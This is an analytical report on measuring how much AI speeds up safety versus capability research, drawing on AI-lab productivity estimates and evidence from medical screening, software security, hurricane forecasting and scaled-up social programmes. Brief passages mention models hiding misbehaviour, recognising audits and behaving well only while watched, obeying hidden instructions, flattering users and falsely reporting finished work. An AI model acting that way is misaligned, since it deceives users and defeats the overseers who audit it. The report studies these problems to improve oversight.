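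A similar speedup happened earlier, probably for a different reason. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best scores started rising 90% faster in April 2024. At roughly the same time, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived and developers began using more reinforcement learning. The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic didn't begin to climb until 2025, so AI writing the code probably doesn't explain the earlier speedup. A near doubling in the rate of progress therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research.

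The 80% guess has a large effect on the conclusion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from METR's estimates that AI currently makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. One gets this figure by taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

If AI explains only half of the doubling, the figure is 1.4. If it explains 80% but overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, the figure is 1.2.

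Data on when progress sped up, and in which teams, could separate AI's effect from other causes. If AI is the cause, progress should speed up soon after staff get a better model, especially in the teams that can use it most. METR may have seen such data, but the public can't tell whether it has. A company could produce this data by giving new tools to randomly chosen teams first.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, estimates how much more productive individual researchers would have to be to account for the doubling. Training compute also contributes to progress, so better algorithms would have to arrive perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding them takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4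 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings the estimate to about 10 times.

Cotra observes that this estimate is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is less impressive because the estimate depends heavily on the weights assigned to labour and compute. With algorithms arriving 2.5 times as fast, equal weights imply 6.3 times as much labour, while a two-thirds weight on labour implies 4 times as much. Cotra acknowledges that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

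All of this concerns tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI cautions that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much, and much safety work is hard to verify.

### Safety research and the rest

None of these surveys, code counts or assessments compares a company's safety teams with its other teams. METR's 349 survey respondents included 71 researchers, but METR didn't report results for safety researchers separately. Its assessment of Anthropic estimated how fast models become more capable, but not how fast people find flaws in them. The closest data on safety work come from METR's own staff, whose job is to evaluate AI models. Claude Code sessions sometimes saved them a great deal of time, yet they reported the smallest gains in value of any group. With so few people and so many possible explanations, this only weakly suggests that safety work might gain less than other work.

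Chan and colleagues recommend that companies measure the difference. Differential uplift can be written as

differential uplift = uplift in safety work / uplift in capability work

where capability work is work that makes models more capable. A figure below 1 means that AI is helping safety work less. Chan and colleagues think this could happen because safety is harder to measure, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour. But AI also frees researchers' time for oversight, leaves more detailed records than people do, and can monitor other AI agents around the clock.

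The numerator and denominator of the ratio have to use the same measure of uplift. Coding is eight times faster for the engineer in the last row of the earlier table. If a safety team and a capability team both worked like that engineer, but a company measured the safety team on its new tasks (4.5) and the capability team on its old ones (1.78), it would calculate a differential uplift of 2.5 even though the two teams had identical gains.

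A company learns little about safety from even a correct ratio unless it also tracks the errors that get past its reviewers. Suppose capability teams make 1,000 changes a month, 20 of which contain a serious error. Reviewers read all of them and catch 80% of the errors, so four escape. With AI, the capability teams make 2,000 changes, 40 of which contain a serious error. Reviewers can now read 1,500 changes, 50% more than before, and still catch 80% of the errors in those. They catch 24 errors instead of 16, but the number that escape rises from four to 16.

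The differential uplift here is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Raising it to 1 would let reviewers read all 2,000 changes at the same standard, but eight errors would escape, twice as many as before AI. To keep the number at four, reviewers would have to read every change and also raise their detection rate to 90%.

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. AI can widen this gap if it produces more work to review, if its errors are harder to notice, or if the company responds by employing fewer people who understand the code. The researchers propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects, and warn against relying on any one of them. For example, if a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions and also finds more defects in AI-generated work, the combination is more worrying than either trend alone.

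Test scores and staff surveys are the easiest metrics to collect for comparing safety with capability research, but they have the weaknesses described above. Randomized comparisons of people and AI would be better but need much more work. The oversight metric that takes the most effort is a retrospective check of whether reviewers caught the errors they should have. It can only count errors that somebody eventually found, unless the company planted some itself.

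## Records from medicine, software security and weather forecasting

Doctors, programmers and weather forecasters have used AI in safety-critical work for long enough to compare test results with what happened afterwards. The longest record is from breast screening, where early software did well in tests but didn't make radiologists more accurate in everyday use, and may have made them less accurate.

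### Software that passed its tests

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) for radiologists to check. Much of the early evidence came from selected mammograms, on which the software marked a high share of the cancers. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

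Researchers followed 43 American mammography facilities between 1998 and 2002, during which seven adopted computer-aided detection (CAD). Afterwards, radiologists at those seven flagged 84.0% of the women who had cancer, up from 80.4%, but the later period included only 156 cancers, so the increase could easily be chance. They correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%, and biopsies rose by a fifth. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

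A larger comparison covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the result, so inexperience doesn't explain it. In both studies, overall accuracy, measured by weighing cancers caught against false alarms, was significantly lower with CAD. The radiologists weren't randomly assigned to use CAD, and they may have saved it for harder cases. But the 107 who worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it.

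That last result comes from a subgroup, so it needs some caution, but it is plausible because people may look less carefully where the software has marked nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

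Tests on selected images are also misleading because cancer is rare. Suppose a program flags 90% of women with cancer and 10% of healthy women. In a test set with 100 of each, it raises 100 flags, and 90 are right. Among 10,000 women at an ordinary screening, perhaps 50 have cancer, so the program raises 45 correct flags and 995 false ones, and only 4% of its flags are right. A radiologist who has dismissed twenty false flags in a row may well dismiss the next flag. Results from AuditBench, where every model is flawed, could mislead in the same way.

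The choice of comparison also matters. Two people normally read each mammogram in England, and *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial there of whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. The result is useful to a programme short of radiologists, but it doesn't show whether CAD makes a given reader more accurate.

### A trial with 106,000 women

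The Swedish MASAI trial tested much newer AI on patients from the start. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI's score therefore determined which mammograms got a second reading, whereas CAD had only added marks for someone to check.

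The first results gave the number of cancers found at screening and showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, took two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported that count in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

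| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. That is the best single estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial hasn't shown that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and 18% is just inside that limit. Keeping interval cancers at about the same level or better with little more than half the reading is still an achievement.

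A trial that could reliably detect a true 12% reduction would need about 1,900 interval cancers, which would take roughly 1.2 million women at MASAI's rates. MASAI had 175 interval cancers. England is now recruiting for a larger trial, EDITH, which will cost £10 million over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that EDITH will invite nearly 700,000 women. At MASAI's rates, that many women would have almost 1,200 interval cancers. The number could be higher because England screens women only every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear.

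### Why cancers between screenings are the better measure

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the patient. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery that doesn't help the patient. Doctors can't tell afterwards which cancers were harmless, because they treat the ones they find. A count of cancers found therefore includes both detections that helped patients and detections that harmed them.

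Interval cancers are less ambiguous. Most are found because they cause symptoms, and they tend to grow faster and be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, so they are the ones a better test ought to catch. Farber, Houssami and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology*, recommend looking at both counts together.

| Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | Likely explanation |
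|---|---|---|
| More | Fewer | Screening catches more of the dangerous cancers |
| More | The same or more | Many of the extra cancers are harmless or slow-growing |
| Fewer | More | Screening misses more of the dangerous cancers |
| Fewer | Fewer | Screening finds fewer harmless cancers and more dangerous ones |

MASAI's estimates belong in the first row, but its margin of error doesn't exclude the second. Per 1,000 women, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers and there were 0.21 fewer interval cancers, or about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. The other six might be cancers that the next screening would have found at a later stage, or they might be overdiagnosed. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small, invasive ones that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But, as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three analyses measured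 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The rise in sensitivity looks like independent confirmation, but it isn't. Sensitivity here is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

If all 1.4 extra cancers had been harmless and AI had not affected interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% (5.0/6.76) to 78% (6.4/8.16), about two thirds of the improvement in the trial.

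When the Australian state of New South Wales moved from film to digital mammography, its radiologists found more cancers, but false alarms and interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings after a clear result) also became more common. According to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*, a rise in cancer across the population explained part of the increase in detected cancers but not the increase in interval cancers.

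The same problem can arise when developers update an AI product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of the AI used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version matched radiologists more often on the cancers they had found, giving its top score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%. But it was no better at flagging cancers they had missed. It gave its top score to 44.5% of the earlier, apparently clear mammograms of women who went on to have interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

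A safety team could similarly count the flaws it finds before release and the serious failures that surface in models it has passed. If the first count rises after the team adopts AI and the second doesn't fall, many of the extra findings probably didn't matter much. The team would need to adjust the second count for how widely people use each model, since a popular model has more chances to fail.

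### When the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the video as they work. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, in which AI helped doctors find at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, up from 40.4% without it, mostly because they found more small ones.

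The gain looks smaller in some records of ordinary practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when using AI and 27.3% without it. They found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, in 5.6% of patients with AI's help and 5.7% without it. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that it is still unclear whether finding more tiny growths prevents any deaths.

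Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors do without AI once they are used to having it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using it routinely in late 2021. The detection rate of the 19 experienced doctors fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

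Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but many other things could. The study had no group of doctors who kept working without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so the "before" and "after" periods also fall in different seasons. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), gave several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

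Even if AI did cause the drop, three months of data can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had become less vigilant, a lapse that might wear off in a week. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, suggests that doctors may learn from the AI over time. The Polish result is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it doesn't justify a firm belief that AI erodes skill.

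Any loss of skill would also distort measurements of uplift. Suppose doctors using AI find adenomas in 35% of patients both this year and next, while their unaided rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%. Measured uplift nearly doubles, from 6.6 points to 12.6, although no patient is better off. An audit team that compares its work with and without AI every year could likewise mistake a loss of skill for a greater benefit from AI, so it should track both rates as well as the difference.

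### Simulated cases and real patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. As Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system solved 80% and the physicians 47%.

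These differences are very large, and the study's design is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is. But the study measures how well an AI diagnoses simulated patients, and a hospital has to decide whether to use it on real ones. The very hard cases are unusual, and somebody eventually solved them. In a clinic, many patients have nothing serious, some never get a firm diagnosis, and patients forget or leave out symptoms. An AI that is excellent at recognising rare diseases might also suspect them too often and send healthy people for tests that carry risks.

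A trial on patients would have to randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without the system. Months later, doctors who didn't know which kind of care each patient had received would determine the correct diagnoses. The researchers would then count missed diseases and unnecessary tests and treatments, and record how the patients fared. Doctors treating the control group would need access to whatever they normally use, including specialists and other AI tools.

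Such a trial would also show what doctors do with the system's advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Physicians with access scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and doctors may have become better at using AI since. Still, we can't tell from MAI-DxO's scores how much of its advantage would remain if a doctor were using it and free to ignore its advice.

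Hospitals can't count on noticing a bad system either. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that developed it had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Staff couldn't have worked out the miss rate because they saw only one alert at a time.

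### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Software security has an advantage over medicine because people can often confirm an AI's report of a vulnerability the same day by running an attack on a test copy of the program. But attackers can still exploit a confirmed vulnerability until the program's maintainers write a fix and users install it.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. A critical review by VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed.

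That figure probably makes the work look worse than it is. Many reports may be too recent for anyone to have acted on, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws that are still listed as open in the ledger. If they fixed the most dangerous flaws first, 217 fixes could provide much of the possible benefit. A fairer measure would be the share of flaws reported in a given month that were fixed within 30, 90 and 180 days, calculated separately for severe and minor flaws.

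AI's uplift can differ greatly between finding flaws and fixing them. Suppose a project's maintainers receive ten valid reports a month and fix all ten, but could fix at most 12. AI then raises the number of reports to 100. Flaws found rise tenfold, but fixes rise by only 20%, and the backlog grows by 88 a month. The extra reports may still help if the maintainers can pick out the worst flaws, though this takes time they could have spent on repairs. An AI that writes reliable repairs would then help far more than a better one for finding flaws.

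AI companies could easily end up in the same position with alignment audits. A developer that learns of 300 strange behaviours in a model a week before release can't retrain the model to remove them all. It has to know which ones are dangerous and whether fixing one causes another. Counting the flaws that remain in the released model would measure progress better than counting the findings, although only known flaws can be counted.

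### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and it now ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry compared the model with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

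There is good reason to trust these figures. Forecasters publish where they expect a storm to be before it gets there, so nobody can adjust a forecast to fit the result. Satellites and aircraft then track each storm's actual path, whether or not the forecast was good. The error is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one, measured the same way for the official forecast and every model. If the official five-day forecast is off by 200 miles on average, a forecast that is 30% better is off by 140.

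Forecasters also have a good way to allow for luck. Some seasons bring storms that are easy to predict, so a drop in average error doesn't prove that forecasting has improved. They therefore compare each forecast with a very simple one, based only on the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error / simple forecast's error)

If the simple forecast is off by 400 miles and the official one by 100, skill is 75%. In an easy year, both errors fall, so skill may not change. Similarly, a safety team could run the same basic audit on every model to see whether flaws have become easier to find.

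The 2026 figures cover only part of one season, and a model that forecasts a storm badly at noon will probably do so again six hours later, so hundreds of forecasts may amount to only a handful of independent tests. The figures also don't measure the uplift from giving AI to forecasters, because they compare the DeepMind model alone with the centre's forecasters, who can see its output. The forecasters did worse at five days, perhaps because they gave the model too little weight or avoided sudden changes between forecasts, which can confuse the public even when they make the forecast slightly more accurate. To measure the uplift, the centre would need a second team to make forecasts without AI.

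### Prompt, independent and frequent outcomes

Hurricane forecasters can measure their performance so well because outcomes come quickly and often, and don't depend on anyone's opinion. Medicine and software security fall short of these conditions in different ways.

| | When people learn the answer | What settles it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane paths | Within five days | The storm's observed position | After every forecast |
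| Breast screening | Up to about two years later in MASAI | A later diagnosis | Fewer than two interval cancers per 1,000 women |
| Software flaws | Often within days for a reported flaw, perhaps never for a missed one | Running the program, or an attack | Often for reported flaws, rarely for missed ones |
| Alignment audits | Perhaps never | Often the judgement of people or other AI systems | Rarely, for the most serious failures |

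Having many cases can partly make up for waiting a long time for outcomes. MASAI's researchers had to wait two years, but they still got an informative answer because the trial included more than 100,000 women. An AI company might release ten models in that time. If it audited five with AI help and five without, and one of the ten later failed badly, the company would learn almost nothing about the audits.

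Storm forecasts are also easier to check because they don't affect the storms. A radiologist who finds a tumour sends the patient for treatment, a programmer who finds a security hole closes it, and an auditor's report may lead a company to retrain a model. In each case, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Medical researchers get round this by randomizing patients, but a company that believed a model was dangerous could not responsibly release it to a random half of its users to test that belief.

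Alignment work also has to allow for models that can recognise an audit and might behave well until it is over. A long record of accurate audits on honest models would then be a poor guide to how the next audit will go. None of the other fields has this problem in quite the same form. Tumours and storms don't behave differently because someone is watching, and although attackers do hide, the program they attack doesn't help them.

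All three properties are achievable for everyday failures, though. Models obey hidden instructions, flatter users and falsely report finished work often enough for auditors to count the cases, and for some of these failures the records can show what happened. Before each release, some auditors working with AI and others working without it could write down how often they expect each failure in the first month of use. An outside group could then check a random sample of real sessions and score both sets of predictions. Within a year or so, a company would know whether AI made its auditors better at predicting ordinary failures, a result no company has published so far.

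## Why results from pilots shrink at scale

A pilot is a small trial of a programme that an organisation might later adopt widely. The measured benefit often shrinks when the programme expands, as happened with early breast-screening software. Economists have found several causes by comparing small trials with wider use in fields such as energy saving, schooling and job counselling. Sometimes luck made the pilot's result too high. In other cases the result was right for the people and places in the pilot, but the larger programme reached different people, relied on different staff or changed the conditions around it. Repeating the pilot would correct for luck but not for these differences.

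### Small trials and unpublished failures

Nudges are attempts to change what people do, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that leave their options and financial incentives almost unchanged. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials by two American government "nudge units", which covered 23 million people. On average, nudges increased the share of people who took the desired step by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

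The working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), helps explain the gap. The typical group in a journal trial had 484 people, so the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. The typical group in a government trial had 10,006, enough to detect an effect of 0.8 points. DellaVigna and Linos also estimated that only about one in ten trials without a significant result were published. If a nudge's true effect is two points, most small trials will miss it, and those that find a significant effect will mostly have overestimated it by a lot through chance. The government units kept records of every trial, so their average includes those without a significant result.

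The 2022 version attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. For example, academic researchers more often dealt with people in person, while the government units relied more on letters and emails. So most of the benefit that seemed to disappear at scale never existed. The remaining 1.4 points are still worth having, because a better letter costs almost nothing extra to send.

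People who know the published research may expect too much from the next programme. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of the government units' average result, the median answer was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. The median forecast from people who worked on nudges in practice was much closer, at 1.95. A company that reads only about successful AI tools could easily overestimate the next one too.

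The chance that a positive finding is true depends partly on how often such ideas work:

chance of being true = power × prior / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

The prior is the probability, before the trial, that the idea works. Power is the probability that the trial detects a real effect. Suppose 1,000 auditing tools are each tested in a separate trial, and 100 of them help. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 80 useful tools and 45 useless ones produce positive results, so 64% of the positive results are correct. With 30% power, only 30 useful tools produce positive results, along with 45 useless ones, and the share that are correct falls to 40%.

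Low power also exaggerates real effects. Suppose an AI tool truly raises the detection rate from 40% to 50%. The imaginary trial with 40 auditors would detect this only about a quarter of the time, because the measured rise must be at least 15 points to be significant. The significant results from many such trials would average about 20 points. A company that adopted the tool because of one of these results would, on average, get half the benefit it expected, even though the tool worked as well as it had in the trial.

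### The first places to sign up

The American company Opower designed letters that compare a household's electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized homes and suggest ways to save energy. By February 2013, 58 utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2012) uses these trials to study how well early results predict later ones.

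In the first ten trials, which covered 508,000 households across the country, the letters cut electricity use by 1.7%. Allcott used these results to predict savings in the other 101 trials, adjusting for differences such as how many homes had electric heating. Despite the size and spread of the sample, the predictions were about half a percentage point too high. That is a large error, since the average saving across all 111 trials was only 1.3%.

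Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and achieved smaller savings. Allcott points out that starting with the most responsive customers is often sensible. However, it made the first ten trials a poor guide to the rest, even though each trial was sound. A smaller experiment, with about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, had found effects three to six times as large as those in Opower's first ten trials.

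Allcott also describes a medical case with more serious consequences. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck, using only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found the operation fairly effective, its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

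### The same contract from a charity and a government

Several trials in developing countries had found that extra teachers on short-term contracts improved pupils' learning. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether it mattered who ran such a programme. They randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three equal groups. Each school in the first group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, each school in the second got one through the government on the same terms, and schools in the third got none.

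After adjustment for the schools' earlier test scores, pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those in the control group, while the effect in the government's schools was close to zero (0.02). It is uncertain whether the two effects really differ. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adjusting is reasonable because the groups had somewhat different scores at the start, but the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference just includes zero. A second method of adjustment gave a slightly larger difference, with an interval that just excludes zero.

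Records of how each programme ran make it more plausible that the difference between them was real. According to *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, the charity's teachers were present 72.7% of the time and the government's 62.8%. Salaries arrived two months late in the charity's schools and three months late in the government's. The charity also made monitoring visits to more of its schools than the government did.

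Politics probably mattered too. In October 2010, four months after the pilot began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Bold and colleagues think this gave teachers in the government's part of the pilot less reason to believe their jobs depended on good work. A small charity programme would probably not have provoked such a dispute. The national programme also left out the features that had worked best in the pilot, which were higher pay for contract teachers and training for parents to oversee them. Schools with both had gained about 0.4 standard deviations, though few schools had tried that combination.

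### A shortage of experienced teachers

In the 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned pupils and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or regular ones of 22 to 25. *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions* (Krueger, 1997) found that pupils' scores rose by about 4 percentile points in their first year in a small class. In 1996, encouraged partly by this experiment, California paid schools to cut class sizes for their youngest pupils from about 30 to 20.

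California needed far more teachers to reduce class sizes. Bohrnstedt and Stecher (2002), in *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California*, report that the number teaching these age groups rose by 46% in three years, from 62,226 to 91,112. The share without full credentials rose from 1.8% before the programme to 12.5% in its second year. Most of the teachers without full credentials went to schools with the most disadvantaged pupils.

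*Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) estimates the effects of class size and teacher experience separately, in standard deviations of schools' average scores.

| Change | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fewer pupils in a class | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| A first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience | −0.10 | −0.07 |

A class that became smaller but got a first-year teacher therefore gained almost nothing. Small classes still helped when teacher quality stayed the same, so the Tennessee result wasn't wrong. But because Tennessee's experiment was too small to use up the supply of experienced teachers, it couldn't show what would happen when a whole state tried to hire them at once.

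Most of this harm was temporary, because the share of inexperienced teachers returned almost to its old level within a few years. The official evaluation couldn't establish how much the programme had raised test scores, because almost every school had adopted it by 2001, leaving no good comparison group. Introducing it more gradually would have eased the hiring problem and left some schools for comparison.

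### Gains at other people's expense

A French programme gave unemployed young graduates more intensive help finding work, with about 30 clients per adviser instead of the usual 120. Such help might increase total employment, or it might only move some people ahead of others who want the same jobs.

Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They randomly set the share of eligible job seekers to be offered help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose who would receive the offers. The markets at 0% show how people fare when nobody around them is getting help from the programme.

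Preliminary figures in a 2012 presentation by Crepon, Duflo and colleagues show how much this can matter. Among unemployed men in areas with the programme, those with an offer of help were 5.1 percentage points more likely to find a lasting job than those without one. But the men without an offer were 3.9 points less likely to find such a job than men in areas with no programme. The real gain for men with an offer was therefore

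5.1 − 3.9 = 1.2 points

and the others had lost out. An ordinary trial, which compares people with and without help in the same area, would have reported 5.1. The presentation found no such losses among women, and the average loss for both sexes together wasn't statistically significant.

The published paper concludes that the gains were temporary, that they came partly from displacing other job seekers, and that there was very little net benefit. J-PAL's *job placement and displacement* (2013) also reports no lasting rise in employment.

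### When a result is ready for wider use

*2017 Klein Lecture* (Suskind, Al-Ubaydli and List, 2020) divides the problem of scaling into three elements: the strength of evidence needed to act, the properties of the population, and the properties of the situation. The studies above fit this framework well, and each element suggests a remedy.

| Element | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
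| Strength of evidence | Luck and missing failures inflate the result | Nudges | Repeat the trial and report every result |
| Population | The first participants respond unusually well | Home energy letters | Include typical people and sites from the start |
| Situation | Staff, supplies or competition differ at scale | Teachers in Kenya and California, job seekers in France | Test the programme under the conditions of wide use |

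Repeated positive results quickly strengthen the evidence that an effect is real. Starting from a prior of 10%, one positive result from a trial with 80% power raises the probability that the idea works to 64%, and a second independent one raises it to 97%. With 30% power, it takes three positive results in a row to reach 96%. But these are only probabilities that the effect exists in places like those in the trials. Allcott's forecast for Opower was too high even though it followed ten good trials.

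Typical sites are hard to include because organisations can refuse to take part. Tests under realistic conditions are also harder to interpret, since a poor result may mean that the idea is bad or only that ordinary staff carried it out badly. In the Kenyan experiment, the charity and the government ran the same programme at the same time, which avoided this ambiguity.

Results can also vary a great deal for reasons nobody has identified. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that results differed widely across a new collection of evaluations. Government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after accounting for sample size, which makes the Kenyan result look less like an isolated case. Taking each study's features into account appreciably reduced the unexplained variation.

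A forum post, also called *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, quotes Vivalt's finding that after one significant positive result, the next was significant and positive only about 32% of the time, insignificant 61% of the time and significantly negative 7% of the time. If every effect were real but every study had 30% power, only 30% of repeats would be significant, so the 32% figure doesn't mean that the other two thirds of programmes failed when repeated. The 7% is more worrying, because low power alone would rarely make a helpful programme look significantly harmful.

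### Which causes affect AI-assisted safety work

No company appears to have published the effect of an AI auditing tool both in a pilot and after all its auditors adopted it. So the evidence about how the benefit changes at scale comes from narrower studies, and some of the proposed causes are only predictions.

| Cause | Why the benefit might change | Evidence in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Expert early users | The pilot uses unusually skilled or keen staff | Expected |
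| Well-specified pilot tasks | Many real failures have no clear test | Partly observed: an agent's method that did well on a small, clearly scored task gave no detectable gain in a production test |
| Scarce expert reviewers | AI produces more findings than experts can check | Expected in audits, already visible in software security |
| Models replaced between pilot and use | Staff end up with a different tool from the one in the pilot | Replacement observed, effect on uplift unknown |
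| Audited systems that change | Flaws become harder to find | Observed with planted flaws: tools that worked on some models failed on harder ones |

Unusual participants could make a pilot's result too high or too low. People who are good at using AI will probably get more from a new tool than their colleagues, but expert auditors may gain less than novices. A company that asks for volunteers will probably get enthusiasts, whereas METR's second trial of programmers probably lost many of those with the most to gain.

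Some of the shrinkage can be predicted when a pilot uses only well-specified tasks. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points for failures that have a clear test and does nothing for the rest. A pilot that covers only failures with clear tests will measure an uplift of 20 points. If those failures make up 30% of the failures in an audit team's real work, the overall uplift will be 6 points.

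A shortage of reviewers could work much as the shortage of teachers did in California. Imagine that AI raises everyone's detection rate by 10 points, and that new reviewers find 15 points fewer flaws than experienced ones. The company expands its auditing to keep up with the extra output, and the share of new reviewers rises from 10% to 50%. The average detection rate then changes by

10 − (0.5 − 0.1) × 15 = +4 points

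so more than half the gain disappears, although the tool helps every reviewer exactly as much as it did in the pilot. As in California, the loss would shrink as the recruits gained experience. Experience with AI models may take longer to acquire, though, if the models keep changing.

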